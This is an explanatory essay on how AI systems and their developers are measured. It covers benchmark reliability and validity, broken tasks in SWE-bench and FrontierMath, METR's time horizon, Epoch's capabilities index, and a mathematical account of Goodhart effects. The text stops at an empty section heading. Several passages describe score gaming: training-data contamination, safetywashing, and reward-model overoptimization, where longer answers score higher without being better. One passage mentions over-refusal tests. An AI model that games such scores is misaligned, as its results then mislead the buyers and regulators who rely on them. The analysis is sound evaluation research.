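# Measuring AI Systems and Their Developers, and How Scores Get Gamed

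## What is measured, for whom, and where Goodhart's law came from

People measure both artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them. Testers give a system such as a chatbot a few hundred maths problems or programming tasks and publish the share it solves. Other organisations read a company's safety policies and grade the company. Buyers, regulators and the developers themselves act on the results. But nobody can directly observe most of what they want to know, such as whether a system is good at programming or a company takes safety seriously, so each measurement relies on an observable stand-in. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of such a stand-in to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems optimise for it.

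### Constructs, proxies and scores

A construct is the quality we want to know about, a proxy is the observable quantity we use in its place, and a score is a particular value of the proxy. In a school maths exam, the construct is a pupil's understanding of mathematics, the proxy is the number of right answers to thirty questions, and a pupil with 24 right answers has a score of 24. The exam works as long as pupils who understand more also get more questions right. A pupil who has seen the questions beforehand gets a higher score without understanding more. Gaming is raising a score in ways that, as in this case, do not raise the construct, or that raise it much less than the score suggests.

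A test of an AI system's coding ability has the same structure. The construct is how well the system programs; the proxy is the share of programming tasks for which its code passes automatic checks. The two can diverge even if nobody cheats. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the code runs correctly but the people who receive it often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. The pass rate would not reflect this, so somebody would have to watch real users to notice the problem and then add a test of how readable the code is.

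In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw a finer distinction between the criterion, the feature that makes an answer good (such as correctness or fluency), and the metric, the mathematical function that turns the criterion into a number. They warn that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits the original purpose. The two are easy to confuse in AI because the constructs being measured are often vague. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers deliberately build today's text- and image-generating systems without one particular use in mind, which has encouraged testers to try to measure things like "general intelligence" rather than narrower targets that would be easier to define.

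### Models, systems and companies

Published scores are usually listed under the name of a model, the trained program that turns an input into an output, but the name alone doesn't identify what was tested. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to also record the version, the architecture if known, and whether they tested a general model or a variant trained further for a specific purpose.

They also ask for the operational context, because a model is always tested inside a harness, the software that provides its tools, memory and instructions and limits its time and cost. The context also includes whether testers reached the model through a programming interface or a consumer product, the setting that controls how random its answers are, and how much text it may produce. Changing any of these may change the score even when the model stays the same. Even with all of them fixed, the same question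 can produce different answers on different runs. A statement that a model "scores 70%" is therefore shorthand for how it scored in a particular harness, on a certain number of attempts.

Few evaluations of generative AI cover more than the system itself. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count of evaluations up to December 2023, in which fewer than 6% considered how people interact with the system and fewer than 10% considered the broader context of its use.

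Evaluating a company means examining its conduct: whether it has a working process for managing risk, whether it does what its published policies promise, and what it discloses. No set of test questions for a model can measure this, though how the company treats its own test results may be part of the evaluation.

### The instruments

| Instrument | What it consists of | Usual object | Form of the result |
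|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | A model in a harness | Quantitative |
| Leaderboard | A public ranking, by benchmark score or by people's votes between pairs of answers | A model in a harness | Quantitative |
| Capability evaluation | An investigation of what a system can and cannot do, including things its makers did not plan | A model in a harness | Mostly quantitative, often with a qualitative study of failures |
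| Index | A list of scored items (indicators) that graders combine into a total or a grade | A company | Quantitative on the surface, with qualitative judgement underneath |
| Audit | An examination of a developer's claims and practices by outsiders with access to non-public information | A company, its systems or both | Mostly qualitative findings, sometimes a verdict of pass or fail |
| Expert judgement | The considered opinion of people who know the field | Any of these | Qualitative, unless someone asks for a rating |

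The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. A capability evaluation may consist entirely of benchmarks, and many numbers are based on opinions. Chatbot Arena, a well-known leaderboard, ranks systems by asking people to compare two systems' answers and pick the better one. Other evaluations use a second AI model to mark the answers. Carro and colleagues advise against using a marker from the same family as the model under test, since models tend to favour their own output.

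The vocabulary is also unsettled. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, complains that people use "audit", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke bad behaviour, shows why this matters. Some red teams look for harms nobody has thought of, which requires a broad mix of people with a free hand but reveals little about how often a safeguard fails. Others check whether a particular safeguard holds, which requires specialists, a definition of failure and a protocol, and they will probably miss unforeseen harms.

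Bogen suggests ignoring the labels and placing each assessment on two scales, scope and independence. Scope runs from an open-ended search for possible harms to a single metric with a defined requirement. Independence depends on who chooses the systems to examine, who chooses the questions, and who decides what to publish. The two vary separately, so a company can run a very precise test on itself, and an outsider can explore with no fixed plan. Precise tests are, in Bogen's account, the most effective at forcing action because a result beyond a stated limit is hard to dispute, but they also give developers an exact target.

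Cost also affects which tests people use. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford University, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on high-end processors for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits together still cannot assure how a system will perform in different fields or for different groups of users.

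### Who uses the results, and why they try to move them

People nevertheless use these results far outside research. Weidinger and colleagues list their use in release decisions, marketing, third-party criticism, procurement guidelines and public policy debates. Carro and colleagues add that organisations use capability evaluations to work out whether a system can take over particular tasks, and that the European Union's AI Act builds benchmarks into several of its main provisions. Investors can also use the results to gauge which company is ahead.

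Each of these uses gives someone a reason to care about the score apart from what it measures. If buyers compare products by benchmark, or a company wants investors to see it as the leader, the company gains from a higher score whether or not its product is better. Researchers need to show that a new method beats previous ones, and a comparison that flatters the new method helps them publish it. Regulation can instead give a developer a reason to want a low score, if a high score on a test of dangerous capability would bring duties or a delay. A developer deciding on a release may therefore want its model to look strong on the tests that customers read and harmless on the tests that governments read. A company rated in a safety index wants more points, and publishing a policy may earn them with less effort than changing how its engineers work.

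None of this requires bad faith, and some of the pressure is deliberate. Bogen sorts the aims of assessment into four groups: to inform, to evaluate, to communicate, and to change the behaviour of those assessed. She observes that nearly all proposed aims rest on the assumption that assessment will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks it finds. An assessment with that aim fails if it exerts no pressure. Goodhart was describing this kind of pressure in a setting unrelated to computers.

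### Goodhart on money

In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they chose an intermediate target they could manage, the quantity of money. Economists count money in several ways, depending on which kinds of bank deposit they include, and call each count a monetary aggregate. According to Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country chose the aggregate that had until then shown the most stable relationship with total incomes, and so with inflation. Britain adopted a new system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

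By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. Goodhart grants that some deterioration was to be expected in a period with an oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a boom and bust in property. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the very aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he proposed the law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

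Goodhart describes his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", resting on limited observation and no deeper analysis. That modesty is fair. If a central bank picks the strongest-looking of several relationships, part of its apparent strength was probably luck, and it will tend to weaken afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target. The pattern he noticed therefore has at least two possible causes, lucky selection and reactions to the target, and his remark does not separate them.

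A regularity can also fail without anyone manipulating anything, because it was never causal. Suppose that sales of wedding rings rise and fall with the number of births. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have about as many babies.

Goodhart also had manipulation in mind, both by the people being controlled and by the authorities. The people being controlled adjust their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities want to show that they have met it, and Goodhart notes that they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to claim success. Anyone who grades AI companies in the hope of improving them has a similar interest in reporting that the companies improved.

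### Campbell on social indicators, Lucas on forecasts

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to tell whether social programmes work, reached a related conclusion at about the same time as Goodhart. He probably reached it first, since versions of it go back to 1969. Campbell's law, in its mid-1970s form, is that the more people use a number such as a crime rate or a school test result to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor.

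Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both. Under pressure to raise the rate, officers distorted it by failing to record some complaints, or by recording them only after solving them. The pressure also damaged the justice system itself. Prosecutors bargained with suspects over pleas, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

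Another of Campbell's cases is closer to AI testing. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, schools hired contractors to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and agreed to pay them according to the gain in each pupil's test score. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. (The counterpart in AI is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data.) They defended themselves by saying that the contract had defined the goal as a better score on that test, and that they had delivered it. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators where teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the aim. He called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

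In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas published the argument now called the Lucas critique, which is narrower and more rigorous than the other two. He criticised the practice of estimating a relationship from past data and then using it to predict the effects of a new policy. The past relationship reflects decisions that people made under the old policy, and a new policy gives them reason to decide differently. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher. Governments took it to mean that they could raise employment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relationship no longer holds. In Lucas's argument, the relationship fails because people respond sensibly to new circumstances, without anyone cheating.

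Goodhart says that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is rather more general, since it also covers the conduct of the authorities. He thinks his law caught on because it was simpler to state.

### How the wording hardened

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. She took the idea from Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, which gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, is about the spread of audit through British universities and uses the upper second-class degree as its example. The more students and employers expect everyone to get that grade, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

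That example differs from what Goodhart saw in the monetary figures. A degree class that nearly every student reaches no longer distinguishes between them, but that may be because students have improved. The example doesn't show that the measure was ever inaccurate.

The newer wording is also much stronger. Goodhart said that a statistical regularity will *tend* to collapse when it is put under pressure for control. Strathern's sentence covers every measure and every target, and doesn't allow for a measure that degrades a little but remains useful. Writers on AI often mistake the strong version for the original. Carro and colleagues, for example, quote it as Goodhart's law without mentioning Strathern. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) return to the 1975 sentence, note how widely later writers have stretched it, and argue that it covers several distinct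 kinds of failure. The choice of wording affects what one expects of a benchmark. Strathern's version makes any score that developers compete over a bad measure by definition, while Goodhart's gives a reason to suspect the score and investigate how far it has drifted.

Goodhart himself has kept to the weaker claim. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy, 2023), which he co-wrote, applies the law to the kind of algorithm lenders use to decide who gets credit, and keeps the 1975 wording, including "tend to".

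## When a score measures what it claims to measure

A benchmark score can be misleading even if nobody has tried to raise it. The answer key may contain mistakes, two graders may disagree about the same work, or the tasks may have little to do with the ability the benchmark is named after. To work out how far gaming has distorted a score, we first need to know how accurate the score was without it.

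Psychologists have long tested qualities that nobody can observe, such as personality, and they look for two properties in a test. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement, or giving the same work to a second rater, produces the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim people make about the quality being tested. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

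### Reliability

A model's answers vary from run to run, even in a fixed harness. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 32 runs of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of very hard, mostly unpublished maths problems. The model solved 29% of the problems on a single run but 46% at least once in the 32 runs. With a tenth of the text allowance it had scored 25%, although it had exceeded that smaller allowance on only 3% of the problems, so some of the difference between 25% and 29% was probably chance.

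The number of tasks also limits precision. If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that could have been set, a pass rate of p on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points in each direction, so a two-point lead may well be luck. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or a statistical test.

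Changing the instructions can also change how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its own rankings of models with those from Stanford's HELM project on the same benchmarks. On ten benchmarks the two agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 means an identical order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). On four others, where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label, the correlation was 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so these figures are rough.

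Human judges disagree too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a report of a real problem in a project's code and has to write a patch, a set of changes that fixes it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, asked people who maintain three of the projects whether they would accept a set of patches. The patches included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who did not know where any patch came from, accepted only 68% of these. They had to work without some of the automatic checks they normally use, which may explain part of the disagreement, but METR also attributes some of it to subjective judgement.

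Benchmark reviewers also have trouble agreeing with each other. When two of the experts who worked with Bean and colleagues assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who grade AI companies have the same trouble.

### Content validity, and the review of 445 benchmarks

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists check for this in several ways, which Bean and colleagues apply to AI. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct, the quality it is meant to measure. Convergent validity means that its results agree with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of different constructs. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict how a system will later perform in real use.

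AIME, an American school mathematics competition, shows how content validity can fail. It bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that pupils can handle by hand. A high score therefore does not show that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers, and a claim that the model is "good at maths" goes beyond what the questions cover.

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, a language model and 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and the reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about each. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested, as is common with qualities like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% used only items from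 data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% used some such items. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

These figures describe what authors wrote, and a benchmark may be sound even if its authors never argued for it. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But the review shows how often users have to take validity on trust. It also shows that validity depends on what claim the scores are used to support. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, generally valid as a measure of school maths, but ask for more clarity when people use its scores to make claims about logical reasoning. They also think that contamination has probably helped raise its scores over time, and that an analysis of the models' errors would have made it more useful.

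### Faulty tasks

A simpler failure occurs when the scoring rejects right answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to compile in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks.

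In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task came from a patch that fixed three problems, but the description mentions only one of them and the tests check all three.

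The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones a model had struggled with. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. That is still well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that the benchmark uses only problems whose fixes the maintainers had accepted, but OpenAI's examples show that the tests that come with a good fix may accept only that fix.

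Suppose that every correct solution to the 82 tasks fails and that the other 418 tasks are sound. A perfect programmer without inside knowledge would then score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. On this assumption, fewer than three points were left to gain, not the 19 there appeared to be.

Faulty tasks can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, which gives it 397 passes, or 79.4%. Model B is weaker at programming and solves 90% of the sound tasks, or 376. But B's training data included some of the original fixes, and it reproduces the expected details in 31 of the faulty tasks. This raises its total to 407 passes, or 81.4%, and puts it ahead of A. The figure of 31 comes from OpenAI's audit, in which GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Without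 this contamination, B would have scored 75.2% and ranked below A. Faulty tasks that affect all models equally lower the scores and narrow the gaps between them, but mostly don't change the ranking.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decisions, counting 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249. Neither group examined the tasks the filter didn't flag, so more may be broken.

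Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are too strict, which lowers scores, and others check so little that incomplete work passes, which raises them. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%). Even if it solved every sound task, at least 56 of those passes came from broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 105 by the engineers' count. So subtracting the broken share from 100% does not give the maximum possible score here, unlike in the worked example.

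FrontierMath had even more errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in twenty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. One would expect this if the errors affected all models alike.

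The errors had also affected what people concluded about the limits of AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models then available would solve at most 70% of the problems, even if it ran them all repeatedly. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for those models. With errors in 42% of the problems, much or all of that 20% may have been faulty rather than too hard. Expert-level problems are especially prone to undetected errors, because few people can check them and each check takes hours or days.

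### Predictive validity: would anyone use the code?

A score may not predict performance in real work because the test is faulty or because it leaves out things that matter to users. METR examined the second problem by having the maintainers also review 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with human work, they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. The adjustment divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human patches, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 points below the automatic ones. Some of the rejected patches only had poor style, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem.

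The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty. The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. It is also cautious about signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than the automatic score, by 9.6 points a year. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

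OpenAI found tests that were too strict and METR found tests that were too lenient, and both can be right. METR also checked for excessive strictness and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable patch in only one of 27 tasks, but it was looking at failed patches, most of which were probably wrong. OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing. A pass rate of 70% may therefore include code that no maintainer would accept and leave out code that works.

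### Convergent and discriminant validity

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Disagreement between them can be useful. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of early thermometers, whose conflicting readings led people to look for a more reliable liquid and eventually to understand temperature better.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded eight on which the models scored too much alike or had trouble with the answer format. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured and compared how they ranked the models. Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often did not. Correlations within the groups for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content were frequently near or below zero. The tests may still be sound. "Bias", for example,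 may be a name for several different things, in which case a buyer learns little from a single bias score.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of supposedly different abilities ranked the models in much the same way. Desai and colleagues examined this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once with a single ability shared by both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark was meant to test reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were meant to test reasoning. By this measure, reasoning tests differ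 from each other at least as much as they differ from knowledge tests.

Whether two benchmarks used the same answer format and marking method predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

Discriminant validity matters most for safety, because a developer can present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing*, and found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. Two years later, Desai and colleagues used a wider range of tests and found that rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

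A model's score on the bias benchmark BBQ may partly reflect how well it reasons. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

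These correlations may partly reflect general ability, because the 53 models ranged from very small to very large, and larger models tend to do better at everything. Reading scores would similarly correlate with shoe size among children aged six to sixteen, because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Still, models that scored higher at refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also turns down harmless ones. Treating the abilities as separate improved the predictions for this pairing by 0.062, more than for any other. A safety benchmark can therefore measure something other than capability, and its makers can check whether it does.

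### How METR calculates a time horizon

Since single benchmarks go out of date quickly, some organisations combine many results into one long-running scale. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR calculates it in five steps:

1. It assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current set has 228.
2. It times skilled people on the tasks, and estimates the time where it has no successful human attempt.
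3. It runs the model on each task several times and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))). Here t is the time that the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the horizon.
5. It reports h, the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

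Suppose the fit gives a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. The model has a 77% chance of completing tasks that take people one hour and a 23% chance of completing tasks that take them sixteen hours. Its horizon at 80% reliability is only about 48 minutes. The hours always refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs.

The calculation assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and that success falls off along a curve of this shape. The result also depends on who the people are, since a newcomer to a project may need several times as long as someone who works on it every day. Any fault in the scoring also affects the result, including the kind of leniency that METR found in SWE-bench Verified.

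The main difficulty in measuring the strongest models is a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, so one more success raises a model's success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. A horizon well beyond 16 hours therefore comes mostly from extending a curve that METR fitted to shorter tasks.

### How Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, without needing to know how long the tasks take humans. Many scores are missing because nobody runs every model on every test. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, such that the expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))). A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

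Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took different ones. Suppose every benchmark has a steepness of 1, and model A scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. The formula puts A's capability one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's. Model B never took the old benchmark but scores 50% on the new one, so its capability equals the new benchmark's difficulty. That is one unit above A's capability and two units above the old benchmark's difficulty, so the formula predicts that B would score 88% on the old benchmark. The units have no natural size, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

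Faulty tasks can distort results more here than in a plain percentage. In the formula, every benchmark has a maximum score of 100%. If the real maximum is 83.6%, as in the SWE-bench example, a model that scores 80.9% has solved nearly 97% of the solvable tasks. With a steepness of 1, its raw score places it 1.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while its corrected score places it 3.4 units above. Fitting the steepness reduces some of this error, but the formula's maximum stays at 100%.

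The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Desai and colleagues found support for this on capability benchmarks, where a single shared ability predicted the answers almost as well as separate abilities did. But they tested only tasks with one question and one answer, not long tasks in which a model has to use tools and recover from its own mistakes. If some models are much better at long tasks than their other scores suggest, a single number will obscure the difference.

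## Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

Faulty tasks and inconsistent graders make a score inaccurate before anyone tries to raise it. Optimising for the score makes these inaccuracies matter more, because a search for high scores also finds cases where the score is too high. Quality then sometimes improves less than the score suggests, sometimes stops improving, and sometimes falls while the score keeps rising.

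Manheim and Garrabrant trace these outcomes to four mechanisms. In their model, a "regulator" is anyone who uses a metric to make decisions. The regulator wants to maximise a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, so they accept whatever scores above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. The effect is regressional if selecting for the score also selects for noise, and extremal if selection leads into a region where the old relationship does not hold. It is causal if the regulator's own action breaks the relationship, and adversarial if somebody with different goals breaks it. Several of these effects often occur together.

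### Regressional: selecting for luck

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest benchmark score. The winner is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, so its score overstates its quality.

The size of the overstatement follows from a simple model. Let the score be M = V + E, where V is the true value and E is the error. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and they are independent of each other. We want E[V | M = m], the average true value of candidates whose score is m. (The E before the square bracket stands for "average", not for the error.)

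1. For normally distributed quantities, this average is a straight line through zero, b·m, with the slope b = cov(V, M)/var(M).
2. The covariance of V with M is cov(V, V + E) = var(V) + cov(V, E). Since V and E are independent, the last term is zero, which leaves var(V).
3. Also because of independence, var(M) = var(V) + var(E).
4. Therefore E[V | M = m] = m·var(V)/(var(V) + var(E)).

If both variances are 1, the true value is on average half the score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So the winner scores about 3.5 but has a true value of only about 1.8. With a perfect test, the developer would have found a candidate with a true value of about 2.5.

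Selection still works in this model. The slope is always positive, so a higher score means a better candidate on average. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner scores about 5.4 and has a quality of about 2.7, so both its quality and the gap between score and quality are larger.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional type the easiest to beat, since we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount each score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both are right, because discounting corrects our estimate of how good the winner is but doesn't find a better winner if all the scores are equally noisy. If some scores are noisier than others, discounting can change which candidate we choose. For example, if candidates' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one that scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.6,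 while one that scores 2 on a test with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether this is Goodhart's law, since the original law does not seem to be about noise. The objection has some force, because the relationship between V and M in the formula is the same before and after selection. But the formula is a useful baseline because it gives the loss to expect when nobody cheats and that relationship holds. A larger loss needs another explanation.

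### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

People usually trust a proxy because it tracked the goal in ordinary cases, but extreme scores may come from unusual cases where it no longer does. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. In model insufficiency, people have simplified the true relationship in a way that causes little error within the range they observed, but not beyond it. In a change in regime, the relationship itself is different outside that range. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

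An example from AI is the reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among the chatbot's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this can fail. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even past the length at which more words stop helping. Suppose the true quality of an answer of L hundred words is L − 0.05L². Quality rises almost in proportion to length at first, from 0.95 at 100 words to 1.8 at 200, but it is zero at 2,000 words.

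Selecting for extreme scores can also fail when the error is pure noise, if very large errors are common enough. If errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a very high score requires a good candidate as well as luck. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, so a single huge error becomes the most likely explanation of a huge score.

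Suppose true values are normal with a variance of 1, and one candidate in 1,000 triggers a scoring bug that adds a random number of points between 0 and 1,000. The best-scoring of 10 candidates has an average true value of about 1.5, because the bug rarely appears among so few. With 100 candidates the figure rises to about 2.3. With 1,000 it falls to about 1.2, because more often than not at least one candidate has triggered the bug. With 10,000, about ten candidates have triggered it, and the winner is almost always the one with the biggest bonus. Its true value is on average about zero, no better than a random pick. (A real heavy tail has no largest error, but over this range the example behaves in the same way.)

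Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. As the threshold t rises, the average true value of candidates that score above t returns to the average of all candidates, so that selection gains nothing. The proof assumes that:

- the true value V and the error E are independent;
- V has a finite average;
- E is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, under which the sum of two errors passes a very high level about twice as often as one error alone does;
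- V has a much lighter tail than E, in the sense that tᵖ·Pr(V > t)/Pr(E > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

But they also proved that stronger selection raises the average true value, V, without limit if V has no upper limit, the error is independent of V, and the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential curve, as a normal distribution's does.

This good result requires independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is normal with variance 1, candidates with V between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all other candidates get exact scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. Yet nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, because such errors are much more common than true values of that size. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value goes to 0 in the limit.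 I think it should go to 1, because selection among the mediocre candidates favours those at the top of their range. In either case, stronger selection eventually stops raising the average true value.

The heavy-tailed case does not fit neatly into the taxonomy, because the error is noise, as in the regressional type, but the harm appears only at extreme scores. People who use scores need to know whether real errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to test this. They scored 30,000 random strings with one or the other, and 16,000 strings from a chatbot with one of them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. This evidence is indirect, because they had no measure of true quality and so could not observe the errors.

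A benchmark score between 0% and 100% cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but profits or speed-ups can. Capping such a measure removes the tail, but Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### Causal: acting on the wrong variable

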